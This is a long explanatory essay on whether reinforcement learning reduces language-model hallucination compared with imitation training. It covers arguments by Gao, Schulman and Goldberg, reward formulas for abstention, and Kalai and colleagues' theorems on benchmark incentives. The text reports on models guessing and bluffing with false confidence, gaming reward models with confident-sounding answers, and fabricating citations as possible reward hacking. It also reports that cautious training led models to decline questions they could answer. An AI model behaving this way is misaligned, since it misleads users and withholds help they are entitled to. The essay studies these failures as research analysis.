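# Does reinforcement learning make language models hallucinate less than imitation does?

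## What the argument says and where it came from

A language model hallucinates when it makes a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, such as citing a court case that never happened. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI traced part of the problem to the training step in which a model learns to copy answers that people wrote. They argued that because people know things the model doesn't, copying their answers teaches it to assert things it doesn't know. The proposed remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training adjusts it toward the ones that score higher. With the right scoring, the model should learn to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

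### How developers build a chatbot

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large part of the internet. At every position the network gives each possible token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This also makes the network's predictions fairly well calibrated, as John Schulman said on the podcast Talk RL. Of the tokens to which it gives an 80% probability, about 80% turn out to be correct. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, as UC Berkeley's Kara Manke reports, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT.

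A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that such a model may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important. All of these follow questions in ordinary writing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range by continuing the same next-token training on prompts paired with answers that people wrote. Researchers also call this behavior cloning, because the model reproduces behavior that a person demonstrated. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations, with access to suggestions from a model. It mixed these dialogues with the training data of InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions.

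Reinforcement learning (RL) uses prompts without target answers. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No simple program can score an answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to do it. Human labelers compare answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces their choices. Mitchell (2023), in *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, a guest lecture at Stanford, uses the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

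P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 2 between the scores, for example, corresponds to labelers choosing A about 88% of the time. The developer then uses RL to train the model to score highly, minus a KL penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one training started from. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually takes more than one round. Schulman explained on Talk RL that the model comes to exploit errors in the reward model, so developers collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and train again.

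Developers have since added RL on tasks with verifiable answers. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists this stage after instruction tuning and RLHF. The original argument predates the general use of this stage and was about SFT followed by RLHF.

### Gao's post and the ChatGPT announcement

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, set out the core of the argument in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) starts from the fact that the person demonstrating a task may know more than the model, or less, and that cloning doesn't account for the difference.

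His example concerns clarifying questions. A person with good common sense seldom needs to ask any. A model with worse common sense ought to ask more often, but cloning gives it the human's rate of asking, since that rate is part of what it copies. Where the person went ahead because she knew some missing detail, the model goes ahead too, and it has to get the detail from somewhere. In effect it draws a guess from its own expectations and then acts as confidently as if it had observed the fact. (Gao backs this up with a one-line identity from probability theory.)

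A developer could try to fix this by writing everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. Gao thinks this is hopeless in practice because so much of what people know in any exchange stays implicit. Worse, if the developer forgets an item, nothing in the model's output shows that it is missing.

The mismatch also causes problems when the model knows more than its demonstrator. The model will gather information it has no use for, then discard it to reach a decision as poor as the human's. The two can also differ in skill rather than knowledge. Gao imagines a person and a model who have the same information but differ in mental arithmetic, and who can use a calculator for a small penalty. The cloned model will use the calculator as often as the person did, which is too often or too rarely for its own abilities. He expected these problems to persist in models far beyond human ability, because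 imitating the demonstrator more accurately doesn't remove the mismatch.

This is consistent with Schulman's point that next-token training makes models well calibrated. A cloned model can be very well calibrated about which words a knowledgeable person would write next, but knowledgeable people don't often write "I don't know," so the model won't often predict those words.

Gao, who first stated the argument, says in one sentence that RL favors calibration because an agent that is consistently over- or underconfident collects less reward. He gives more space to his serious doubts about RL. A reward that captures what people care about is hard to write or to learn, and strong optimization against a flawed one produces unwanted behavior that scores well. A model trained by cloning and then RL could have the problems of both methods, of either, or of neither, depending on how much RL the developer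 allows. Gao also doubts that tuning the KL penalty would help much, because it penalizes changes that improve calibration as heavily as any others. He wants a penalty that is light for changes that improve calibration and heavy for all others.

Others shared Gao's worry about imitation. A commenter on the post cited *Shaking the foundations* (2021), in which Ortega and colleagues examined delusions in sequence models.

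The idea reached a much larger audience in November 2022, through a sentence in OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes writes plausible but wrong answers, and gave reasons why this is hard to fix. One was Gao's mismatch applied to facts: supervised training misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the demonstrator can only use their own knowledge. The other reasons, which concern RL and caution, matter a good deal for the remedy.

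### Star Wars and "Solo"

Schulman made the argument more fully in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, titled "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT." Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, also reported its contents. Goldberg, who had been puzzled about why language models needed RL at all, restated the argument in his note the same month.

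According to The Decoder's report, Schulman divided hallucinations roughly into two types. In the first, the model is completing a pattern, which can lead it to express no uncertainty, accept a false premise in the question, or continue from its own earlier mistake. In the second, the model guesses wrong.

He then offered a simplified picture of fine-tuning, in which the pretrained network contains something like a graph of facts. Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples adds little to the graph, but it teaches the network a procedure for turning the graph's contents into answers. In this picture, the network "knows" a fact if the fact is in the graph and the procedure can find it.

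Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi." This fact appeared many times in the pretraining data, so the network can lower its training error by retrieving the stored fact and stating it. The same procedure will work well on questions about other films. The example therefore trains the network to answer correctly without teaching it new information.

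Suppose the data also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo," and that this film never appeared in the pretraining text. The target answer is correct, but the network could not have produced it from its stored facts. Training still pushes the network to output a title, so it can learn to answer questions about a film's name with a title whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. When it is later asked about another film that did not appear in its training text, it will produce a title for that one as well.

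Goldberg describes two possible outcomes when a network is trained on an answer it has no basis for. The network may memorize the question and answer, which does no harm but also little good, since the developer wants behavior that carries over to new questions. Or it may generalize from the example, in which case it learns to make things up. Developers work hard to get generalization, so the better their training works in general, the more harm such examples should do.

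Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds," which is too strong. It depends on the network generalizing from unfamiliar facts, and only experiments can show how much it does that rather than memorizing them. Readers noticed this gap in the comments below his note. One objected that Schulman's picture assumes a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the stored facts alone. When developers update all the weights, fine-tuning can add the fact to the store, as pretraining does, and nobody thinks pretraining on true sentences teaches a network to lie. Another added that training on the "Solo" example will make "Solo" more likely the next time someone asks, which is the desired result. That is a fair reply for that one question, but the network may still carry the habit of making up answers over to other questions, where the "Solo" fact doesn't help. A third reader complained that the evidence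 seemed to point the other way, because in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results the RLHF models hallucinated more than the SFT models.

The argument applies only to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its own knowledge. Goldberg states this limit more clearly than Schulman seems to have done. When the prompt supplies a text to summarize or translate, the demonstrator and the model both have all the information the answer needs, and Goldberg regards supervised training as very effective. The argument also doesn't apply to creative writing, where there are no facts to get wrong.

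Within that scope, the problem is hard to avoid because the people who write or check training answers don't know which facts the network has stored, so they can't identify the "Solo" examples and leave them out. Using another model to write the answers doesn't help. Schulman's example was the recipe behind Alpaca, in which developers fine-tune a smaller model on the answers of a larger one from OpenAI. The smaller model has fewer facts stored, so more of the answers are "Solo" cases for it. He predicted that it would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Goldberg adds the reverse error. Where ChatGPT declined to answer, the smaller model may learn to decline too, even on questions whose answers it has stored. If they are right, a more knowledgeable teacher could lead the student to hallucinate more, even though the teacher's answers are more accurate.

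### What reinforcement learning was supposed to add

According to The Decoder, Schulman proposed using both imitation and RL. Fine-tuning data should include examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits an error. He argued that behavior cloning can teach the model to produce such sentences, but that RL is needed to teach it *when* to produce them, since the right moment depends on what that particular model knows.

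RL needs the first step because it can only strengthen behavior that occurs. Goldberg notes that if a model never writes "I don't know", it never gets a score for it. He too would therefore begin with some supervised examples of abstention, meaning any response that does not assert an answer.

Suppose the model sometimes abstains, more or less at random. Goldberg suggests a reward that gives correct answers a very high score, abstentions a medium-low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one. Answering then scores higher than abstaining on questions like the one about Star Wars, but abstaining scores higher on questions like the one about the Han Solo film, where the model's invented titles are nearly always wrong. The questions look alike from the outside, but they differ in whether the network has the fact. If anything in its internal state reflects that difference, training can tie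 the choice between answering and abstaining to it. The main advantage over demonstrations is that the scorer only has to find out whether the answer is true, not what the model knows.

Much of the argument depends on the "if," and Schulman was optimistic about it. He reasoned on Talk RL that models with calibrated token probabilities must have the information they need to be calibrated about whole statements, so getting them to express uncertainty about as well as a person does "doesn't feel like a insurmountable problem." He was more guarded about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where saying "I don't know" would be most useful. He said a model can recognize facts at the core of its knowledge but will have a hard time with those at the edge.

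In 2024 Schulman told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or offer to call a car. OpenAI wrote something like 30 examples in which the assistant explains that it lacks such an ability, and the model generalized to many abilities that the examples hadn't covered. This result is good evidence that a model can learn from few demonstrations what kind of thing it is. It is much weaker evidence that a model can learn without RL which films it has heard of, because the correct response to a factual question varies from one model to the next and nobody has a list of what each model knows. Every model without an email connection should say that it can't send email, and the person writing the example knows this.

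Perhaps not much of this argument is about RL in the strict sense. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as RL, however the model is updated. Schulman told Patel that someone who wanted to reproduce ChatGPT without RL would need several rounds in which people edit the model's own outputs, a procedure he described as looking a bit more like RL. In both cases the feedback depends on what the model itself wrote, whereas a fixed set of human answers is collected before anyone has seen what the model can do.

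### OpenAI's own reservations

The most basic objection to the remedy appears in the ChatGPT announcement, where OpenAI wrote that during RL training "there's currently no source of truth." Goldberg's reward depends on a scorer that can tell a real film title from an invented one, but RLHF uses a reward model that predicts what labelers prefer, and the labelers may not know which titles are real. According to The Decoder, Schulman conceded that labelers often lack the information to check a statement, and that RLHF therefore relies on human approval, on "what's convincing, what sounds right." Mitchell likewise argues that it is much easier to decide whether one likes a response than whether it is accurate, so human labels encourage truth only weakly. A model trained hard to please an imperfect judge may also come to sound confident. Lambert's course slides on RLHF list verbose, confident-sounding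 answers among the usual signs that a model has learned to game its reward model.

Schulman separately objects that rankings record which of two answers labelers think is better, but not how much better or more correct it is. The Bradley–Terry formula turns rankings into numerical gaps, but the size of a gap reflects how reliably labelers prefer one answer to the other. A small difference in tone that everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than an invented date that few people catch. Training a model to guess only when a guess is worth making requires information about how bad a wrong answer is, which the rankings don't contain.

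Asking labelers for more detail had not solved the problem. For WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that searched the web for its answers, labelers might spend half an hour on a single comparison, but training used only one bit of information from it. Labelers also rated the answers separately on factual accuracy, coherence and other qualities, but Schulman said on Talk RL that using those ratings hardly helped.

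Long answers are even harder to score because they are seldom entirely wrong. The Decoder reports that, in an extreme case, 100 lines of code may contain a single error. One overall score for such an answer gives the model very little information about which sentence it should have left out.

OpenAI found that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The announcement also mentions that ChatGPT could respond that it didn't know an answer, then give the correct one after a slight rewording of the question. ChatGPT had been trained with both SFT and RLHF, yet its "I don't know" was still only a weak indication of whether it could answer.

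OpenAI nevertheless credited RLHF with substantial reductions in untruthful output. As an illustration, it asked two models about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. This is a poor test of RL, because by OpenAI's account the same RLHF methods had produced both models, so the presence of RL can't explain why ChatGPT did better. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had also released an instruction-following model trained with RL, which Schulman told Patel was worse at factuality and at knowing its limitations. He believed that straightforward methods could greatly reduce blatant hallucination without eliminating it.

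### Two claims, and what would count against them

The argument contains two claims, which people usually present as one, but either could be true without the other.

The first claim is that training a model to imitate answers it has no basis for makes it more willing to assert falsehoods elsewhere. To test this, one could fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on correct answers, one with facts the model already has and the other with unfamiliar facts, which it cannot produce under any prompt. The claim would be in doubt if the second copy gave no more false answers than the first on questions outside the training set, or if networks mostly memorized the unfamiliar facts without changing how they answered other questions. A finding that fine-tuned models hallucinate less than raw pretrained ones would not settle the matter, because fine-tuning changes many things at once and the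 claim concerns only one of them.

Schulman's diagnosis could be right even if Goldberg is wrong to conclude that developers "must" use RL. Suppose a developer found out which questions a model can answer and wrote "I don't know" as the target for the rest. If training the model only to imitate those targets stopped the bluffing, that would support the diagnosis but suggest that RL is optional.

The second claim, that RL corrects the problem, has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is that RL can teach a model when to abstain, given a reward that detects falsehoods and scores them below abstentions. Only experiments with such a reward can refute it. The ambitious version is that RL as developers practice it reduces hallucination. This would be false if models produced as many falsehoods after RLHF, or after RL on verifiable tasks, as the SFT models they started from. Comparing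 them with the pretrained model instead would credit RL with whatever SFT had already done. The comparison also has to count correct answers along with wrong ones, because a model that declines every question never says anything false.

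## What each training objective rewards when the model does not know

### Copying someone who knows more

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator wrote. The one-line identity in Gao's post shows the trouble with this:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Suppose a demonstrator who knows a fact h writes text x, and training shows the model x but never h. The closest the model can come to the demonstrator is to match P(x), which averages the demonstrator's behavior over every possible value of h, weighted by how likely each value is given the information the model has. Drawing a value of h at random from P(h), then writing what the demonstrator would have written after observing that value, produces the same texts with the same frequencies. So a perfect imitator of a better-informed person behaves exactly like someone who guesses the missing fact and then acts as if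 they had observed it.

Suppose demonstrators answer questions about the birthdays of people they know, always correctly and always in the form "Her birthday is March 12." A model trained to imitate them is then asked about a woman who never appeared in its training text. It has no evidence favoring any date, so it gives each of the 365 possible answers (ignoring leap years) a probability of 1/365 and gives "I don't know" a probability of zero. It always names a date, and it is right about once in 365 times.

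The clone's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since it assigns each date 1/365 and each date is right 1/365 of the time. But the user sees only one sentence, without the probabilities, in the wording that demonstrators used when they were certain.

Longer training doesn't help, because the clone already has the lowest loss it can reach. The next-token loss on each target answer is −ln(probability), which here is ln 365, or about 5.9. If the clone moved half of its probability to "I don't know," the loss would rise by ln 2, about 0.7, since the demonstrators never write those words. If the demonstrators instead declined one birthday question in ten, and nothing in the question indicated which, the clone would also decline one in ten, because it copies how often the demonstrators don't know.

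The guess also affects the rest of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, including its own. In the demonstrations, the words "March 12" were excellent evidence that the birthday was March 12, because the writer knew it. Once the clone has written those words, it makes the same inference and raises its probability for March 12 from 1/365 to nearly 1, although it has learned nothing about the woman. It may then say that she is a Pisces. Ortega and colleagues examined this kind of delusion, and their remedy was to have the model treat its own outputs as actions, which are not evidence about hidden facts.

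### When a guess pays

RL scores the answer the model wrote, so it can penalize a bad guess. Goldberg connects this to a general point in learning theory, that a learner is much harder to mislead when it can try an answer and find out that it is wrong. Demonstrations supply only positive examples, and a careless demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out the examples that matter.

Let r be the reward for a correct answer, c the penalty for a wrong one and a the reward for abstaining. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p·r − (1 − p)·c on average. This is more than a when

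p > (a + c) / (r + c)

A binary reward has r = 1 and a = c = 0. The threshold is 0, so any guess that could be correct earns more on average than abstaining, and RL gives the birthday clone no incentive to stop naming dates. With +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the threshold is one half. Guessing a random birthday then earns about −0.995 on average, so abstaining is better.

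Ranking a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer, doesn't determine how confident a model must be before it should answer. Scores of 10, 1 and −5 for those outcomes fit Goldberg's suggested reward and favor answering when the chance of being right is above 40%. Scores of 10, 1 and −50 also fit it, but raise that threshold to 85%. A developer who follows the advice can therefore get either a model that guesses fairly freely or one that declines most hard questions.

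The right reward calibrates the model's *decision to answer* but tends to ruin the calibration of its word probabilities, which qualifies Gao's remark that RL favors calibration. Suppose a model has good evidence that a birthday is in March with probability 60% and in May with probability 40%. A clone says "March" 60% of the time and is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Under a binary reward, the model does better by always saying "March," which is right 60% of the time. Enough training will push the probability of "March" close to 100%, even though the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

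*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the poorer calibration of RL-trained models to this difference in objectives. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a consistent result for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RL algorithm. The GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average than the SFT models, but most of their confidence values stayed near 1, as in the base model. SFT made the confidence values more reliable. This result covers only probabilities over labels in decision tasks, so it doesn't show that SFT models are better at declining questions.

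A reward can also ask for a stated confidence in place of a yes-or-no decision about answering. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula from a method called RLCR. If the model states confidence q, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

The average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance of being right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. At the extremes, this matches the +1/0/−1 scheme, because stating 100% earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong, while stating 0% earns 0 either way, as abstaining does.

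### How far RL moves the model from its starting point

With a KL penalty, the model doesn't simply maximize reward. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y, and β is the weight of the penalty, then the best possible trained model gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

Suppose every guess on a question is wrong, the reward is −3 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, and the starting model abstains 1% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of each guess by e⁻³, about 0.05, and leaves the weight of abstaining unchanged. Abstention rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. At β = 0.5, the factor for guesses is e⁻⁶, about 0.0025, and abstention rises to about 80%. These are the optima, so longer training would not raise abstention further. With the heavier penalty (β = 1), a perfectly trained model still answers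 wrongly on about 83% of attempts, even though the reward is the one the argument requires.

The starting rate matters just as much. If the model begins by abstaining 0.01% of the time, the same training at β = 0.5 gets it only to about 4%. If it begins at zero, it stays there, because training multiplies the starting rate. The starting point is usually the SFT model; *Double-Calibration* (2026), for example, measures the KL penalty from that model. So demonstrations in which nobody declines a question teach the model to answer everything and also leave RL with almost no abstentions to reinforce.

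Rare behavior is hard to reinforce even without the penalty, because the algorithm can learn only from answers it samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* makes this point about stated confidence, and it applies equally to abstention. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread. If every answer in a group earns −3, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight and an abstention rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no abstention.

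One of the 365 dates is correct, however. If that date earns a reward of +1, and β = 0.5, the 1% abstention rate and the rewards of −3 and 0 stay the same, the formula gives the correct date 62%, abstention 31% and all the wrong dates together about 8%. At the optimum, RL mostly teaches the model this woman's birthday, though in practice the model might need hundreds of samples to produce the correct date. Whether it becomes more willing to abstain about *other* people depends on how it generalizes, and the case against imitation depends on generalization in the same way.

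### Errors that come before fine-tuning

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to pretraining, which comes before the demonstrations blamed so far. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they prove that pretraining alone should produce false statements, even on text that contains no errors and plenty of abstentions.

Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Mix statements from the training distribution half and half with random errors, and ask a classifier to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If err_iiv is how often this classifier is wrong, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

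err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to false output. It may accept a falsehood, which means the model has a substantial probability of generating it. Or it may reject truths because the model gives them low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text, and most of the plausible statements in that group are false.

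The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the share of real text above the cutoff and the share of the model's own text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The birthday clone is a good check on the formula. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know." The clone gives every date a probability of 1/365, slightly under the cutoff of 1/364, and the demonstrators always name a date. The classifier therefore rejects every true date, err_iiv is one half and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the clone's actual error rate is 99.7%. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text answers 90% of such questions, the bound allows this because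 the model imitates the text poorly, which makes δ 0.9.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a second theorem implies that, as a rule of thumb, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the facts it saw once, but an estimator due to Alan Turing uses their share to predict how often the next question will concern a fact that never appeared in training. The exact bound subtracts corrections for finite data, which are about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model has a hallucination rate close to this minimum.

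This generalizes a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which covered a setting without prompts or abstentions. Neither result covers everything people call hallucination. Publications usually appear many times in training text, so the rule predicts few errors about them, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model of the facts rather than missing data. Their clearest example is letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK," while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly.

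The theorem partly supports and partly corrects the argument about imitation. Pretraining and SFT share an objective, and the version of the theorem with prompts treats its training data as ideal dialogues, so it also applies to a calibrated SFT model. But if the base model already invents birthdays, the habit starts before fine-tuning. The distinctive part of Schulman's claim is that training on unfamiliar facts makes the habit worse, which the theorem does not address. The theorem implies that a developer who wants no invented facts must move the model away from matching ordinary text. That is possible in principle, since a database of answers that returns "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates.

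### Why ordinary grading preserves the errors

Later training could remove the errors, and the second half of the paper is about why it hasn't done so completely. Kalai and colleagues start with binary grading, which rewards guessing however unsure the test-taker is, because some answer always has a chance of earning the point and abstaining has none. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chats on a ten-point scale, and an abstention may score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

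The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds tests of two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The models answered the questions first as written and then with an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
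|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that reports accuracy would put o4-mini almost five points ahead of GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although o4-mini makes nearly four times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −56 and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

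The proposed remedy is to state the grading rule in the question. In the 2025 version, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With these values, the threshold formula gives t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint mistakenly lists 2 for 75%.) The paper calls it behavioral calibration when a model answers or abstains correctly at every stated threshold.

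Stating the rule matters because the right threshold depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit is worse than a wrong guess about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues observe that OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which describes how the company's models should behave, only ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The examples with Goldberg's scores showed that this ranking is compatible with almost any threshold.

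They also tested whether stated rules would make hallucination fixes more attractive to developers. Their fix had a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. On the ordinary test, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 too. Under stated rules, the fix improved all four models' scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, they used a modified version that chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rules was not sufficient by itself. Without the fix, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

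This argument is about evaluation, and applying it to training takes another step. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores, which seems right but is hard to measure. The link is much more direct for RL on tasks with verifiable answers, where the reward is typically the correctness label itself. There the zero threshold applies directly to training, so training doesn't discourage a bluff that occasionally succeeds. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) makes the stronger claim that penalizing abstentions and errors equally makes hallucination worse. The theorem about binary grading doesn't establish this, because a model that already answers almost everything can't start guessing much more often.

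Better accuracy won't eliminate hallucination. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that some questions can't be answered, no matter how large the model is or how well it searches.

### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

*paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 LessWrong post on the abstract and introduction of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that if developers optimize for tests that punish abstention, it is odd that leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their test scores keep rising. It also asks why a developer couldn't train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. The post reruns the paper's opening example, which asks for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know." Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know. DeepSeek's current model invented a date three times in a row, but abstained when the prompt explicitly offered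 that option.

I think the objection refutes the strongest reading of the paper, that benchmarks determine how models behave. It doesn't refute the weaker reading, that binary grading lowers a model's score when it abstains instead of guessing. Some developers accept the lower score, as OpenAI evidently did with GPT-5-mini.

The same author suspects that the paper confuses what the model doesn't know with what the *grader* doesn't know, the problem OpenAI had already acknowledged with human labelers. The survey of benchmarks doesn't address it, because benchmarks come with answer keys.

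Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that the paper names both inability and incentive as causes but never separates them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some had no correct citation, and others had a real one too obscure for a model to be likely to remember. A model that fabricates only because it can't retrieve the source should fabricate equally often on both. Across twelve open-weight checkpoints, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. But fabrication did not rise more where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to fabricate would be strongest, and a second analysis with fifteen checkpoints didn't find that pattern either. Naboulsi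 concludes that reward is a possible cause but not a proven one, since plain instruction-following could explain the same results. That seems right to me, because a model that has learned to supply citations on request will supply more false ones whether or not any reward favored falsehood.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) give the most sweeping reply in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that no reward can teach a language model when to abstain. They say that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it does and doesn't know. They cite experiments in which an external checker prevented all false answers by comparing the model's claims with a structured database and forcing it to abstain when they failed the check. These experiments show that a good external checker works, but they aren't evidence that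 training can't teach a model to abstain.

The SimpleQA figures for GPT-5-mini are hard to reconcile with their view. When free to abstain, the model attempted about 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it attempted nearly all of them, and the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its performance on the original attempts stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the additional ones right. The questions it had declined were therefore much harder for it than the ones it had answered. The network distinguishes the two groups, though imperfectly, and the reward does not depend on whether that counts as knowledge in a philosophical sense.

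### What a proof would need

Goldberg wrote that the case for RL "provably holds." Some of it does. If demonstrators always answer, a model that matches them perfectly never abstains, however little it knows. A reward that scores wrong answers below abstentions makes abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is low enough. To get from there to the conclusion that developers must use RL, and that it will work, one needs several more assumptions:

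- The developer can't tell which questions the model is unable to answer. But a developer can find out by asking the model each question many times and checking the results, and can then write "I don't know" as the target wherever it keeps failing. The bound from Kalai and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because abstentions in the training data don't count toward the share of facts seen once.
- The network generalizes from unfamiliar answers to a habit of answering, instead of memorizing them. Gao's identity describes an ideal imitator, and a short round of fine-tuning on a large pretrained network may be far from that ideal in either direction.
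- The scorer catches falsehoods. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, a scorer that accepts more than half of the invented dates makes inventing dates profitable.
- The reward separates wrong answers from abstentions. Goldberg expects made-up answers to earn bad scores in the long run, but under a binary reward "I don't know" earns the same bad score.
- The starting model abstains often enough for RL to find the behavior, and the KL penalty is light enough to let it grow.
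- The network carries some signal of whether it has the answer, and RL can connect the choice to it. Without a signal, the best policy is all or nothing. If the model can answer half of the questions but can't tell which half, a 75% threshold leads it to decline everything and a 40% threshold leads it to answer everything.
- What the model learns about abstaining carries over from the training questions to the ones users ask.

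Most of these claims look plausible to me, and the evidence for an internal signal is fairly good. But they are empirical, and a developer can get several of them wrong at once. The choice of reward is the easiest to get right. A developer who uses RL with a binary reward loses the advantage it was supposed to have over imitation.

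## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning alone

The case against imitation depends on networks generalizing from unfamiliar facts. Researchers can test this without RL by varying how many of the training answers a model could already give.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Most later work builds on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The experiment started from the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and took its closed-book questions from Wikidata, a public database in which each entry links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the entry that places Paris in France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France."

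To find out which facts the model had, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four similar questions with their answers. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories.

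| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | top answer right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | top answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | top answer never right, but some random draw is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
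| Unknown | none of the 170 answers right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" category holds the unfamiliar facts that the argument is about. The sorting seems reliable, because no model trained on a single category answered more than 3.2% of the unfamiliar test questions correctly.

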